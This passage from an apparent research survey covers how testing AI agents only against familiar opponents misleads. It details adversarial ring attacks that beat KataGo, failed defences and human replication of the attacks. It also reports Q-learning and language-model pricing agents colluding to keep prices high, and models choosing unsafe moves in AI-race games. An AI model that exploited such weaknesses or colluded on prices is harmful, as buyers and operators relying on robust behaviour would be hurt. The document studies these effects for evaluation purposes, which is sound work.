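KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. Within months, the program won nearly every game against the original attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games.

Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later versions. The table gives the cyclic attacks on KataGo's official versions. The third column counts only the training added to an earlier attacker, in days of work by one graphics card (an Nvidia V100):

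| KataGo version | Protection | Extra attack training | Attacker wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 days (from scratch) | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 5 months of attack positions | 1,155 days | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 days | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years, including newer attacks | 293 days | 75% | 56% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker, so testing it only against that attacker would not have shown that it could still be beaten. Tseng and colleagues report that retraining the attacker brought its win rate from 0% back to 92%, but the rate depends heavily on how much KataGo searches, as the table shows.

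They also found an attack without rings, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but lost its effectiveness at higher visit counts. In February 2024, the developers added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the win rate of the cyclic attack had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attack lost all of its games, about 200 in total. Another cyclic attacker, which makes a larger ring, then produced the results in the table's last row.

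Since each fix stopped the attack it was designed for, Tseng and colleagues tried to exhaust the possible attacks by alternately training the program and the attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then froze it and trained the attacker to beat it. Training the program took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attacker took 5,114.

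The final program reliably beat the attackers from the first eight rounds. The ninth attacker won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two attackers trained separately from the nine rounds won 81% and 91% at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096. All of the attackers still captured rings of stones, and their attacks differed mainly in the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. A human who knew how to stop one attack would almost certainly know how to stop them all, but the program had to learn each variant separately.

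Training against attackers also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final program. A developer who compared the two only by playing them against each other would have chosen the original KataGo, which loses 97% of its games to the original attack.

The network's design was another possible cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After more training, which took 409 days of graphics-card time, the attacker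 won 78% at 65,536 visits.

During training, the transformer program became more vulnerable to the original attack as it grew stronger. Convolution is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that tests its judgement of rings. They did not train a program in any other way, so this is a guess. They also cite *ResTNet* (2024), which combined both network designs and resisted the known ring positions better, but not completely.

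These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, when the project began to release stronger versions with a larger network. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those versions, so their results don't show how well current ones would resist such attacks.

### How much a fixed panel finds

Training an attacker takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to know how much of an agent's weakness a ready-made panel of opponents would reveal. Lanctot and colleagues measured this in their benchmark of 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. A game lasts 1,000 rounds, so a program can lose at most 1,000 points. They first recorded each program's largest loss to any of the 43. They then trained eight new opponents against each program, using two learning algorithms and four memory lengths, and recorded its largest loss to those.

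On average, the most damaging existing opponent took 316.1 points from a program, and the best newly trained one took 420.3. Testing against the panel of existing opponents therefore revealed 75.2% of the exploitability that training revealed. This figure compares two averages, so the programs that lose most heavily affect it most. For most individual programs, the share was between 50% and 100%, so a tester who used only the panel could have underestimated a program's losses by half.

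The trained opponents may also have missed some weaknesses because they remembered at most the last ten rounds, while several of the 43 programs use the whole history of the game. An opponent with a longer memory might have won more.

The panel had some advantages that most test panels lack. Many programmers had written its members independently for competitions, and some members existed specifically to beat others. In other games, simple opponents revealed far less:

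| Frozen agent | Result of existing or simple opponents | Result of the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runner | Random or motionless: under 1% wins; normal blocker: 47% | 86% wins |
| KataGo without search, with the passing rule | Four handwritten attacks: almost no wins | 100% wins |
| 43 rock-paper-scissors programs | Worst of the panel: 316 points on average | 420 points on average |

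Beating KataGo with a ring takes a long sequence of moves that all serve one purpose, which an opponent is unlikely to play by accident. A weakness in rock-paper-scissors is usually a simple habit, so there is a good chance that at least one of 43 varied programs exploits it.

Simple opponents are still worth including because they require almost no resources and can expose weaknesses that remain after self-play. Wang and colleagues tested a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, without search or the passing rule. It lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. In Gleave and colleagues' penalty shootout, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

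Testing an agent against old attackers is also useful but incomplete. The ninth attacker from Tseng and colleagues' alternating rounds won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, although the attacker had never trained against that version. The attack that tricks KataGo into giving away two stones won no games against the original KataGo or the transformer program, even when those programs hardly searched.

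### What a failed search shows

An attacker that wins proves that the agent has a weakness. An attacker that loses proves much less, because another one might have won. Exploitability measures the loss to the best possible opponent, and a trained attacker a may fall short of it. With V as the value of the game and u as the agent's average score,

V − u(π, a) ≤ exploitability(π)

The loss the attacker causes is therefore a lower bound on the worst loss an opponent could cause. The experiment cannot show whether that worst loss is slightly higher or many times higher.

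In small or simple games, researchers can calculate an agent's exact exploitability and check how close a trained attacker comes to it. Timbers and colleagues did this for several simple or weak poker and dice players. In most cases, their attacker found between 85% and 100% of the exact exploitability. The exception was a poker player that always calls, meaning that it matches every bet and never raises or folds. Against this player, the trained attacker found only 69%, while an older method designed for poker found 99%. Against a player that moved at random, the trained attacker found 99% and the older method 65%. Running both methods and reporting the larger loss is therefore safer than relying on either one alone.

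A search can also fail because the attacker never begins to learn. In chess, the attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained beat an early version of a program but not versions trained for at least twice as long. The longer-trained versions may have been harder to exploit, but Timbers and colleagues think the attacker found no way to win at first and so received no reward to learn from. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by first training their attacker against weaker versions of its opponent.

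The Go experiments show that failing to find a strong attacker can wrongly suggest that a defence has worked. In the fifth of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 862 days of graphics-card time to train an attacker that still did poorly once the Go program searched even a little. The attackers in the sixth and eighth rounds failed in the same way. The ninth-round attacker then beat the programs from all the earlier rounds, including those three.

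Progress can also be sudden. For a few hundred GPU-days of training, the original cyclic attacker barely improved against KataGo with search, and then it quickly learned to win. So a flat training curve doesn't mean that more training would be useless.

Some agents hold up reasonably well against an opponent trained to beat them. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands. In the two-player game, Solly won 60% of hands against OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, 55% against its reasoning model o3, 48% against expert humans and 44% against a trained attacker. The attacker was the hardest of these opponents, but it won only 56% of hands, whereas trained attackers in Go won nearly every game.

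Solly learned with a method designed to approach an equilibrium, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that family of methods as a possible remedy for Go programs. But Solly's game is tiny compared with Go. Dewey and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better attacker might win more. A larger attacker network did no better, which makes an undiscovered weakness somewhat less likely.

Failure to train an opponent that beats the agent is evidence of the agent's robustness, and a more thorough search makes that evidence stronger. A developer can report, for example, that no attacker won more than 5% of games, along with the number of attempts, the methods, the starting points and the compute used. Training several attackers from different starting points is more informative than one long run, because a single run may get stuck on a poor strategy.

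### From lost games to safety

Critics object to drawing conclusions about safety from these experiments. They argue that trained attackers behave unrealistically and need enormous numbers of games against the agent, and that the attackers' win rate doesn't measure how often the agent would fail in use.

The first objection holds for some attacks. The passing attack on KataGo works only under computer scoring rules, as does the attack that Timbers and colleagues found against another Go program. Under the rules people normally use, the attacker would have lost. But the ring attack works under ordinary rules, and people can carry it out. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won a game after giving the bot a nine-stone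 head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other people have since used the attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

Attacks on defended programs were harder to copy:

| Attack | Program | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Giving away two stones | KataGo, December 2023 | Won at 1 visit, failed at 256 and 512 |
| Ring with a precise inner shape | KataGo, December 2023 | Won at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts |
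| Larger ring | KataGo, December 2023 | Won at 4,096 visits on the third attempt |
| Ring | Transformer program | Won at 65,536 visits, the easiest of the four |

Researchers therefore have to check separately for each attack whether people can use it. The defence gave some protection against humans, but not for long, because people could easily imitate the larger ring.

Realism is a bigger problem outside board games. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that share the agent's surroundings but take no part in its task. The bystanders were rewarded for damaging the agent and delaying its task. In a driving simulator, they reduced the agent's success rate by 80% on a motorway and 40% at an intersection. An attacker therefore does not have to compete with the agent. But these figures reflect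 both the agent's weaknesses and dangers that no driver could avoid.

Tseng and colleagues offer a criterion that could separate the two, which is whether an ordinarily skilled human, taking over at the critical moment without knowing what comes next, would reliably have avoided the failure. KataGo's failure clearly meets this criterion, since even an amateur could save the ring nearly every time. For driving, the criterion would exclude crashes that nobody could have prevented and keep those in which the program made an avoidable mistake.

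The second objection, about access, is correct for training the attacker. Gleave and colleagues trained their attacker for 20 million steps against its target, and the Go attackers also queried their target's network. Operators can make this kind of training harder by limiting how often outsiders can use a system or by watching for unusual play. But anybody can download KataGo and practise against it in private, and customers can query many commercial systems, including language models.

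An attacker trained against one system can also sometimes beat another. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. Pelrine, who could adapt to the opponent, beat Leela Zero with the same idea. Keeping a system secret is therefore weak protection if a similar one is public.

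Freezing the agent resembles how safety-critical systems are deployed. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of these systems usually validate a model and then keep it fixed, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. A fixed model also lets attackers train against a target that doesn't change. Regular updates would make old attacks fail, as they did with KataGo, but each updated system needs testing again.

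The critics are right about how rarely such attacks occur. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their work. The 97% win rate describes games against one opponent, so to estimate the failure rate in use, a developer also needs the share of opponents that will use the attack. If an agent fails in 1% of ordinary games and 97% of games against an attacker, its overall failure rate is about 1.1% when one opponent in a thousand is an attacker, and 10.6% when one in ten is.

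That share can change quickly once an attack is known. After Wang and colleagues published theirs, Go players began to use it, although KataGo had not become any worse. Years of trouble-free use are therefore good evidence about opponents who are not looking for weaknesses, such as most drivers on a road, but poor evidence about opponents who can gain from a failure, such as rival traders or network intruders. Those opponents have a reason to search for an attack and to repeat it once it works.

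## Simulated markets: price collusion with familiar and unfamiliar rivals

Most of the tests described so far made agents look safer than they were with new opponents. Tests of pricing programs can instead make them look more harmful. Two programs that learn together may settle on high prices at buyers' expense, and a test of that pair measures a large harm. If each program later competes with an unfamiliar rival, the high prices may never appear, because they depend on how the two programs learned to respond to each other. Similarly, Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents tagged each other less often when they had trained apart.

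### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simulated market that many later experiments copy. Two sellers each pay 1 for every unit they sell, and in every period both choose a price at the same time. Their products differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses only some of its buyers. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

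q₁ = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A = e^((2 − p) / 0.25) for each seller

and seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 at the end of the first formula accounts for people who buy nothing.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller can earn more in that period by changing its price alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. At the joint-profit price, about 1.93, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. The formulas give these profits per potential buyer:

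| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The sellers face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which undercutting takes the place of defecting. High prices can last if a price cut brings retaliation and the sellers care enough about the future. Suppose that a single undercut ends the high prices for good, and that a seller values profit in the next period at δ times the same profit now. Undercutting gains 0.412 − 0.337 once and loses 0.337 − 0.223 in every later period, so it does not pay if δ is at least

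(0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.40

Economists measure how far sellers have moved from competition towards full cooperation with a collusion index:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint maximum − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive price, where each seller earns 0.223, and 1 at the joint-profit price, where each earns 0.337. If each seller earns 0.320, the index is (0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.85.

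The index measures profits, but high prices are what harm buyers. When both sellers charge about 1.77, the index is 0.85, even though that price is only 65% of the way from the competitive price to the one that maximises joint profit. The two figures differ because profit changes little near its maximum. Some researchers calculate the index from prices instead, which gives lower numbers for the same behaviour.

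### Learners that trained together

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment were Q-learning programs, a simple kind of reinforcement learner. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it stored an estimate of the profit that would follow. After each period it updated the entry it had just used. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, the rule was:

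new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation)

The discount factor, δ, was 0.95, so the sellers weighted the next period's profit almost as heavily as the current period's. They began by choosing prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimated value. They could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and random exploration, with 1,000 runs of each. The average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 and was about 0.85 in the main setting.

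Two controls suggest that the programs had learned more than a habit of charging too much. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Programs with a δ of 0.35, below the threshold of 0.40, reached an index of 0.16, which is almost competitive. Sellers that rounded the competitive price up to the next available price would reach 0.12.

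The researchers also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpret the rival's response as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Many economists call high prices collusion only when such a threat sustains them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and then froze their strategies. Rivals typically responded to a forced price increase just as they did to a cut. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same place from any starting point. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best strategy against the frozen partner raised profits by an average of 17.5%.

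Calvano and colleagues, using a different measure, found that their programs gave up only about 0.2% by not playing a best response, so the size of the possible gain is unsettled. If it is close to 17.5%, the high prices last only because neither program has found the better strategy, and they might not last against a rival that searches for one.

### Learners that trained apart

Firms would probably train such programs in simulation before letting them set real prices, and the simulated rival would differ from the real one. Calvano and colleagues therefore paired their trained programs with new partners. The index initially fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. They contrast this with board games, where most of what a program learns also works against new opponents. Sellers have to coordinate to keep prices high, and different pairs learn different ways to do this.

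The programs in that test kept learning, although they no longer tried random prices. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, switched learning off to test what the programs had already learned. They trained pairs of Q-learners in a similar market with 20 prices, at eight levels of cost. The average index in training was between 0.70 and 0.87. They then paired programs from separate training runs, as in a cross-play table. The runs at each cost level differed only in their random seed, yet the new pairs played competitively on average, and longer play did not restore the high prices.

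When the new rival also had different costs, the index was 72% lower on average than in training. It fell least when the costs were far apart, but mainly because the lower-cost seller then made large profits.

Eschenbaum and colleagues looked for the cause in the programs' strategies. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price reacted differently to the same price cut. In the examples they examined, matching a program from one pair with a program from another could lead to several outcomes, but never to the high price both had charged in training. Each program had learned responses that worked with its training partner but were incompatible with the other program's responses.

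Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with their much larger set of frozen programs. Their price-based index averaged 0.669 with the training partner and 0.134 with a stranger, a drop of 80%. The starting level is comparable to Calvano and colleagues', since a price index of 0.669 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.86. The average of 0.134 describes few pairs well, because prices were either at the lowest available level or scattered over a range above it.

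A regulator who tested only the original pairs would therefore greatly overestimate the prices these programs would initially charge with new rivals. The difference may shrink if the programs keep learning. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the new pairs reached an index somewhat below the original in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high prices return, but they consider the process too slow for real markets.

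Whether it is too slow depends on the market. If prices changed every ten minutes, 40,000 periods would take about nine months, during which costs, demand and competitors could all change. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions can occur within days or even hours in financial markets, although their model does not describe such markets. A test with learning switched off predicts prices soon after release better than prices a year later.

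### Programs that cannot see their rivals' prices

Eschenbaum and colleagues then limited each program's memory to its own last price. These programs learned to charge high prices in some settings, mainly those with higher costs. Where they did, the index was almost the same with an unfamiliar rival as with the training partner.

They argue that the restriction limits overfitting, which is learning details that hold only in training. A program that remembers both prices needs a reply for each of 400 situations, and many of those replies suit only the partner it trained with. If it remembers only its own price, it has 20 situations and has to rely on simpler patterns.

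The effect also follows from the design. Once learning stops, a program that ignores its rival's price charges the same sequence of prices against every rival, as long as it starts from the same price. Two such programs that each learned to charge high prices will therefore keep doing so when paired with each other for the first time.

For the same reason, these frozen programs cannot punish a rival that undercuts them and takes their customers. Their prices stay high against unfamiliar programs of the same design, but a different kind of opponent could easily exploit them. Programs that kept learning in their new pairs earned less than the frozen ones.

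Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the risk of collusion may come less from the market itself than from what firms do beforehand, if competitors agree on how to design their pricing programs or follow the same industry practice. Competitive prices between unfamiliar rivals are therefore reassuring only about the design that was tested.

Prices also depend on which algorithms the sellers use. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, mostly tested learners that observe only their own profits. Most combinations reached competitive prices. High prices lasted only when a small number of sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms, such as Q-learning or UCB, a method that favours options it has tried less often. When the sellers used different algorithms, prices soon became competitive.

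### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices in a market without first training there, so it has no familiar partner in the sense that a Q-learner does. But it may still coordinate better with some rivals than with others. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in Calvano and colleagues' market, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. In each period the model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula, then chose a price and wrote a plan for later periods.

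The instructions set the model's patience by stating a δ of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for impatient ones. Keppo and colleagues ran each combination ten times. A run ended when the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods at the latest:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average period when prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% | 195 |
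| Two impatient models | About 0% | 159 |
| Patient and impatient model | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient models, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 7% | 151 |
| Patient model and frozen Q-learner | 2% | Never |
| Patient model and adapting Q-learner | 8% | Never |
| Three patient models | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient models | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient models | 3% | Never |
| Large and small patient model | 21% | 458 |

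These percentages measure how far prices are above the competitive price, so they are not collusion indices. With two sellers, the price that maximizes joint profit is only 31% above the competitive price, so a 22% increase covers nearly three quarters of that gap.

Differences in patience or information between sellers reduced the price increase by more than half. Differences in patience probably had this effect because an impatient seller has nothing to lose from future retaliation. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient model settled at 1.65 and the impatient one stayed slightly below it, at 1.60. When one seller could not see its rival's prices, it held its price steady and did not respond to attempts to raise prices together. The better-informed seller then undercut it.

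Keppo and colleagues first trained Q-learners in pairs until their strategies stopped changing. They then paired the language model with these Q-learners, which were either frozen or still learning. The price was 2% above the competitive level with the frozen learner and 8% above it with the adapting one. Testing the language model only against the frozen learner would therefore have underestimated the price increase with the adapting one by a factor of about four, while testing it only against a copy of itself would have overestimated the increase with either learner.

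The 2% and 8% figures are less precise than they look. Prices never settled in either case, so both figures come from the lower of the two prices in the final period, averaged over ten runs. Keppo and colleagues describe both cases as competitive, but buyers pay a higher price whether or not it is stable. The 8% is also slightly more than the 7% with unequal information, which they count as moderate collusion.

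The experiment also does not show what prices the adapting pair would have reached with more time. Calvano and colleagues' re-paired learners needed tens of thousands of periods to restore high prices, and this pair had only 1,000. The extra six points could be an early sign of coordination, or they could come from the learner trying different prices and the language model responding to them.

Adding sellers had a mixed effect on prices. Three models charged 2.00 on average, which is the price that maximizes joint profit for three sellers under the demand formula. Keppo and colleagues measured all price increases from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and by that measure the increase shrank with four sellers and almost disappeared with five. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter, to about 1.37 for three sellers and 1.31 for five by the same formula. Measured from those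 prices, the increases are about 46% with three models and 15% with five, so even five models were still charging more than the competitive price at the end of the experiment.

Using models of different sizes did not protect buyers either. When Keppo and colleagues replaced one seller with a 14-billion-parameter model, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended up almost as high. In the run they describe, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. They suggest that unequal ability made one model the leader and the other the follower. Differences between sellers therefore help buyers only if they interfere with coordination.

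The protection was also weaker with GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. Two patient copies charged 57% more than the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive price when one seller was impatient and 42% above it when the sellers had unequal information, both higher than for any two DeepSeek models. Each of these figures comes from only five runs.

The choice of safety measure can also mislead testers. The 57% figure corresponds to a price of 2.31, which is well above the joint-profit price and drives away so many buyers that the sellers' profits fall too. If both sellers charge 2.31, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.24, and the collusion index is just 0.14. A tester who looked only at the index would conclude that the market was nearly competitive.

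### One kind of model, different deployments

Two copies of the same language model can behave very differently if a firm changes the information they receive. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, using a harsher market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every buyer, so the competitive price is close to cost.

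They compared two main ways of deploying a model. In the first, the model sets a price every period after reading the full history, including its rival's prices. In the second, the model receives only a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and does not see the rival's prices. It then assigns a probability to each available price, and a program uses these probabilities to draw the prices for the next periods at random. The second way is cheaper because the firm runs the model less often.

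When the first kind of seller competed with a copy of itself, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15% of the gains from trade. When two sellers of the second kind competed, prices fell close to cost and buyers kept 95%.

To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Having the model choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the joint-profit level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each cut the price index roughly in half, and the complete second deployment reduced it to 0.13. Prices therefore depended more on what the model could observe than on the form of its answer, although results varied widely among the five runs of each version.

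The rival mattered as well. The table shows how the first deployment fared against different opponents in the market with identical products, where the highest allowed price was 0.36 and prices below about 0.13 count as competitive:

| Rival | What happened |
|---|---|
| Script that raises its price after a sale and lowers it after none | Both prices reached 0.36 by period 21 and stayed there |
| Learning algorithm that sees all prices and stays just below the model's | The model gave up its high price after about 200 periods, and both prices fell to about 0.19 |
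| Language model that chooses probabilities each period and sees the rival's prices | One model stayed at 0.36 while the other sometimes undercut it by one step, and buyers paid 0.356 on average |

This seller would look like a reliable cartel partner in a test against the script but much less harmful in a test against the learning algorithm. The rows for the script and the other language model each describe a single run, so they show what can happen but not how often.

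For the second deployment, testing the model against a copy underestimated the harm to buyers. Buyers kept 95% of the gains when two copies competed, but 72–84% when the model competed against four ordinary learning algorithms, with ten runs each. In those runs, the model made 71–72% of the profits by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting with higher prices. Testing against a copy can therefore overstate the harm from one way of using a model and understate it for another.

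Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably prevent high prices. It lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment and in most of Bichler and colleagues' experiments, but in Eschenbaum and colleagues' experiment it made high prices carry over to unfamiliar rivals. A language model can also infer from its own sales that a high price is profitable. In one run, a model that could not see its rival's prices raised its own as the rival did, and buyers paid about 0.26 on average, still twice the upper end of the competitive range.

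### What would have to hold in a real market

All these markets are much simpler than real ones. Demand follows a fixed formula, the set of sellers usually stays the same, and each seller offers a single product. Calvano and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions one at a time. Random changes in demand lowered the index from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on the size of the changes. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the index fell below 0.60. These figures come from programs that had trained together, so they are weak evidence of how programs would behave with unfamiliar rivals in a changing market.

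The language-model experiments cover only a few models, and the results depend heavily on the instructions. Keppo and colleagues' sellers were patient because the prompt specified how much to value future profits. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, the price charged by two patient copies of GPT-5-mini fell from 57% above the competitive price to close to cost. A firm may have little reason to add such an instruction, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had.

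Smaller changes in wording can also affect prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated an earlier GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using two prompts that both asked for long-run profit. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the prompt that warned against undermining profitability, but in only 29% of runs with the prompt that mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. In the original experiment, both prompts had led to prices above the competitive level.

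Jointly trained Q-learners would charge the same high prices in a real market only if their rivals there resembled their training partners in relevant ways. This could happen if competitors bought programs that one supplier had trained together, or if they independently chose a simple design that ignores rivals' prices. Otherwise, the programs would have to keep learning from each other long enough to raise prices, while costs and demand stayed fairly stable.

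Language models could coordinate sooner, since Keppo and colleagues' patient pairs settled within about 200 periods. But the firms using them would have to give them compatible goals and enough information. In either case, coordination would require that few sellers be impatient or willing to search for a profitable way to undercut the others. German petrol stations provide some evidence on whether it matters if all local competitors use pricing software.

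A test with the training partner can show that high prices are possible, but a regulator who wants to predict actual prices also needs tests with unfamiliar rivals, including some with fixed policies and some that keep learning. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) adds a further check by rating each trained policy on how much it colludes with its training partner and how well it withstands a rival that plays a best response. A policy that colludes strongly but withstands such a rival poorly may look alarming when tested with its training partner, yet lose its high prices as soon as one competitor learns to undercut it.

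## Tests of language models against different counterparts

Language models, including the sellers in the simulated markets, learn mainly from text and have rarely trained against the opponents in their tests. If one does badly with a new counterpart, overfitting to a training partner is therefore not the obvious explanation.

A language model can still adapt within a conversation, as the learners in the prisoner's dilemma did within a game. A test of one or two exchanges may end before the model adapts.

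Safety tests often pair the tested model with a fixed prompt, a recorded user or another model playing a part. Fixed prompts and recordings, such as the user messages in OpenAI's deployment simulation, cannot respond to what the tested model writes. A model playing a part can, but it may not write or react as a real user would.

### Two predictable opponents

Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple test of whether a language model adapts to its opponent. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play 50-round matches against two rule-following bots, with three matches for each pairing. The models received the result of each round and could adjust their play. Both bots followed their main rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss and chose at random after a draw:

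- The "win-repeater" repeats its move after a win. After a loss, it plays the move that beats its own last one.
- The "loss-repeater" repeats its move after a loss. After a win, it plays the move that its own last one beats.

A player who knew these rules could finish about 30 wins ahead of either bot. The table gives the average number of rounds won minus rounds lost, including results for people who had played the same bots:

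| Player | Against the win-repeater | Against the loss-repeater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |

Language models exploited the win-repeater better than people did, but they did worse than people against the loss-repeater. A test using only the win-repeater would therefore have suggested, wrongly, that language models are better than people at exploiting predictable opponents in general. Much of the models' ranking also reversed, since the two that did best against one bot did worst against the other.

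Much of the difference arises because many of the models, after losing a round, tended to switch to the move that their own last move would have beaten. For example, a model that loses with scissors against rock tends to play paper next. Paper will probably beat the win-repeater, which tends to play rock again, but lose to the loss-repeater, which tends to switch to scissors. The models kept this habit against both bots, whereas people adjusted. Against the loss-repeater, people repeated a winning move over 20 percentage points more often, which is the right reply to a bot that repeats its losing moves.

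The models therefore did well against the win-repeater largely because their habit happened to suit the bot's rule. Models that reason in text before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had no clear advantage. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and three matches per pairing are too few to rank them reliably. The experiment is better evidence of how misleading a single scripted opponent can be than of what current models can do.

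### Races between copies

Testing a model against copies of itself raises a different problem, because changing the model changes both the player and the opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which companies race to develop AI. In each round, every company chooses Safe or Unsafe without seeing the others' choices. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. In the two-player version, Unsafe also earns 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival does.

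The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front wins 100 points, and companies that tie share the prize. The winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to its share of Unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind keeps its small earnings and faces no such risk.

Pham and colleagues compared seven models, each racing copies of itself, with people who had raced other people in an earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

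These rates do not show how the models would behave in a race against people. A cautious model that raced a copy of itself also had a cautious rival. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two companies that always play Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, it finishes ahead and can expect about 99 points even at the highest risk, while the company that always plays Safe gets 8.6. Two copies that both keep playing Safe never face a rival that gets ahead this way.

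Copies also tend to stay level with each other, so some positions rarely arise. In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues told some models to act as executives who were very willing to take risks. Under this instruction, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe nearly every time and was behind the leader in only 22 of 1,350 decisions. A tester could learn very little from those races about how the model behaves when it is behind, which is when people might be expected to take more risks.

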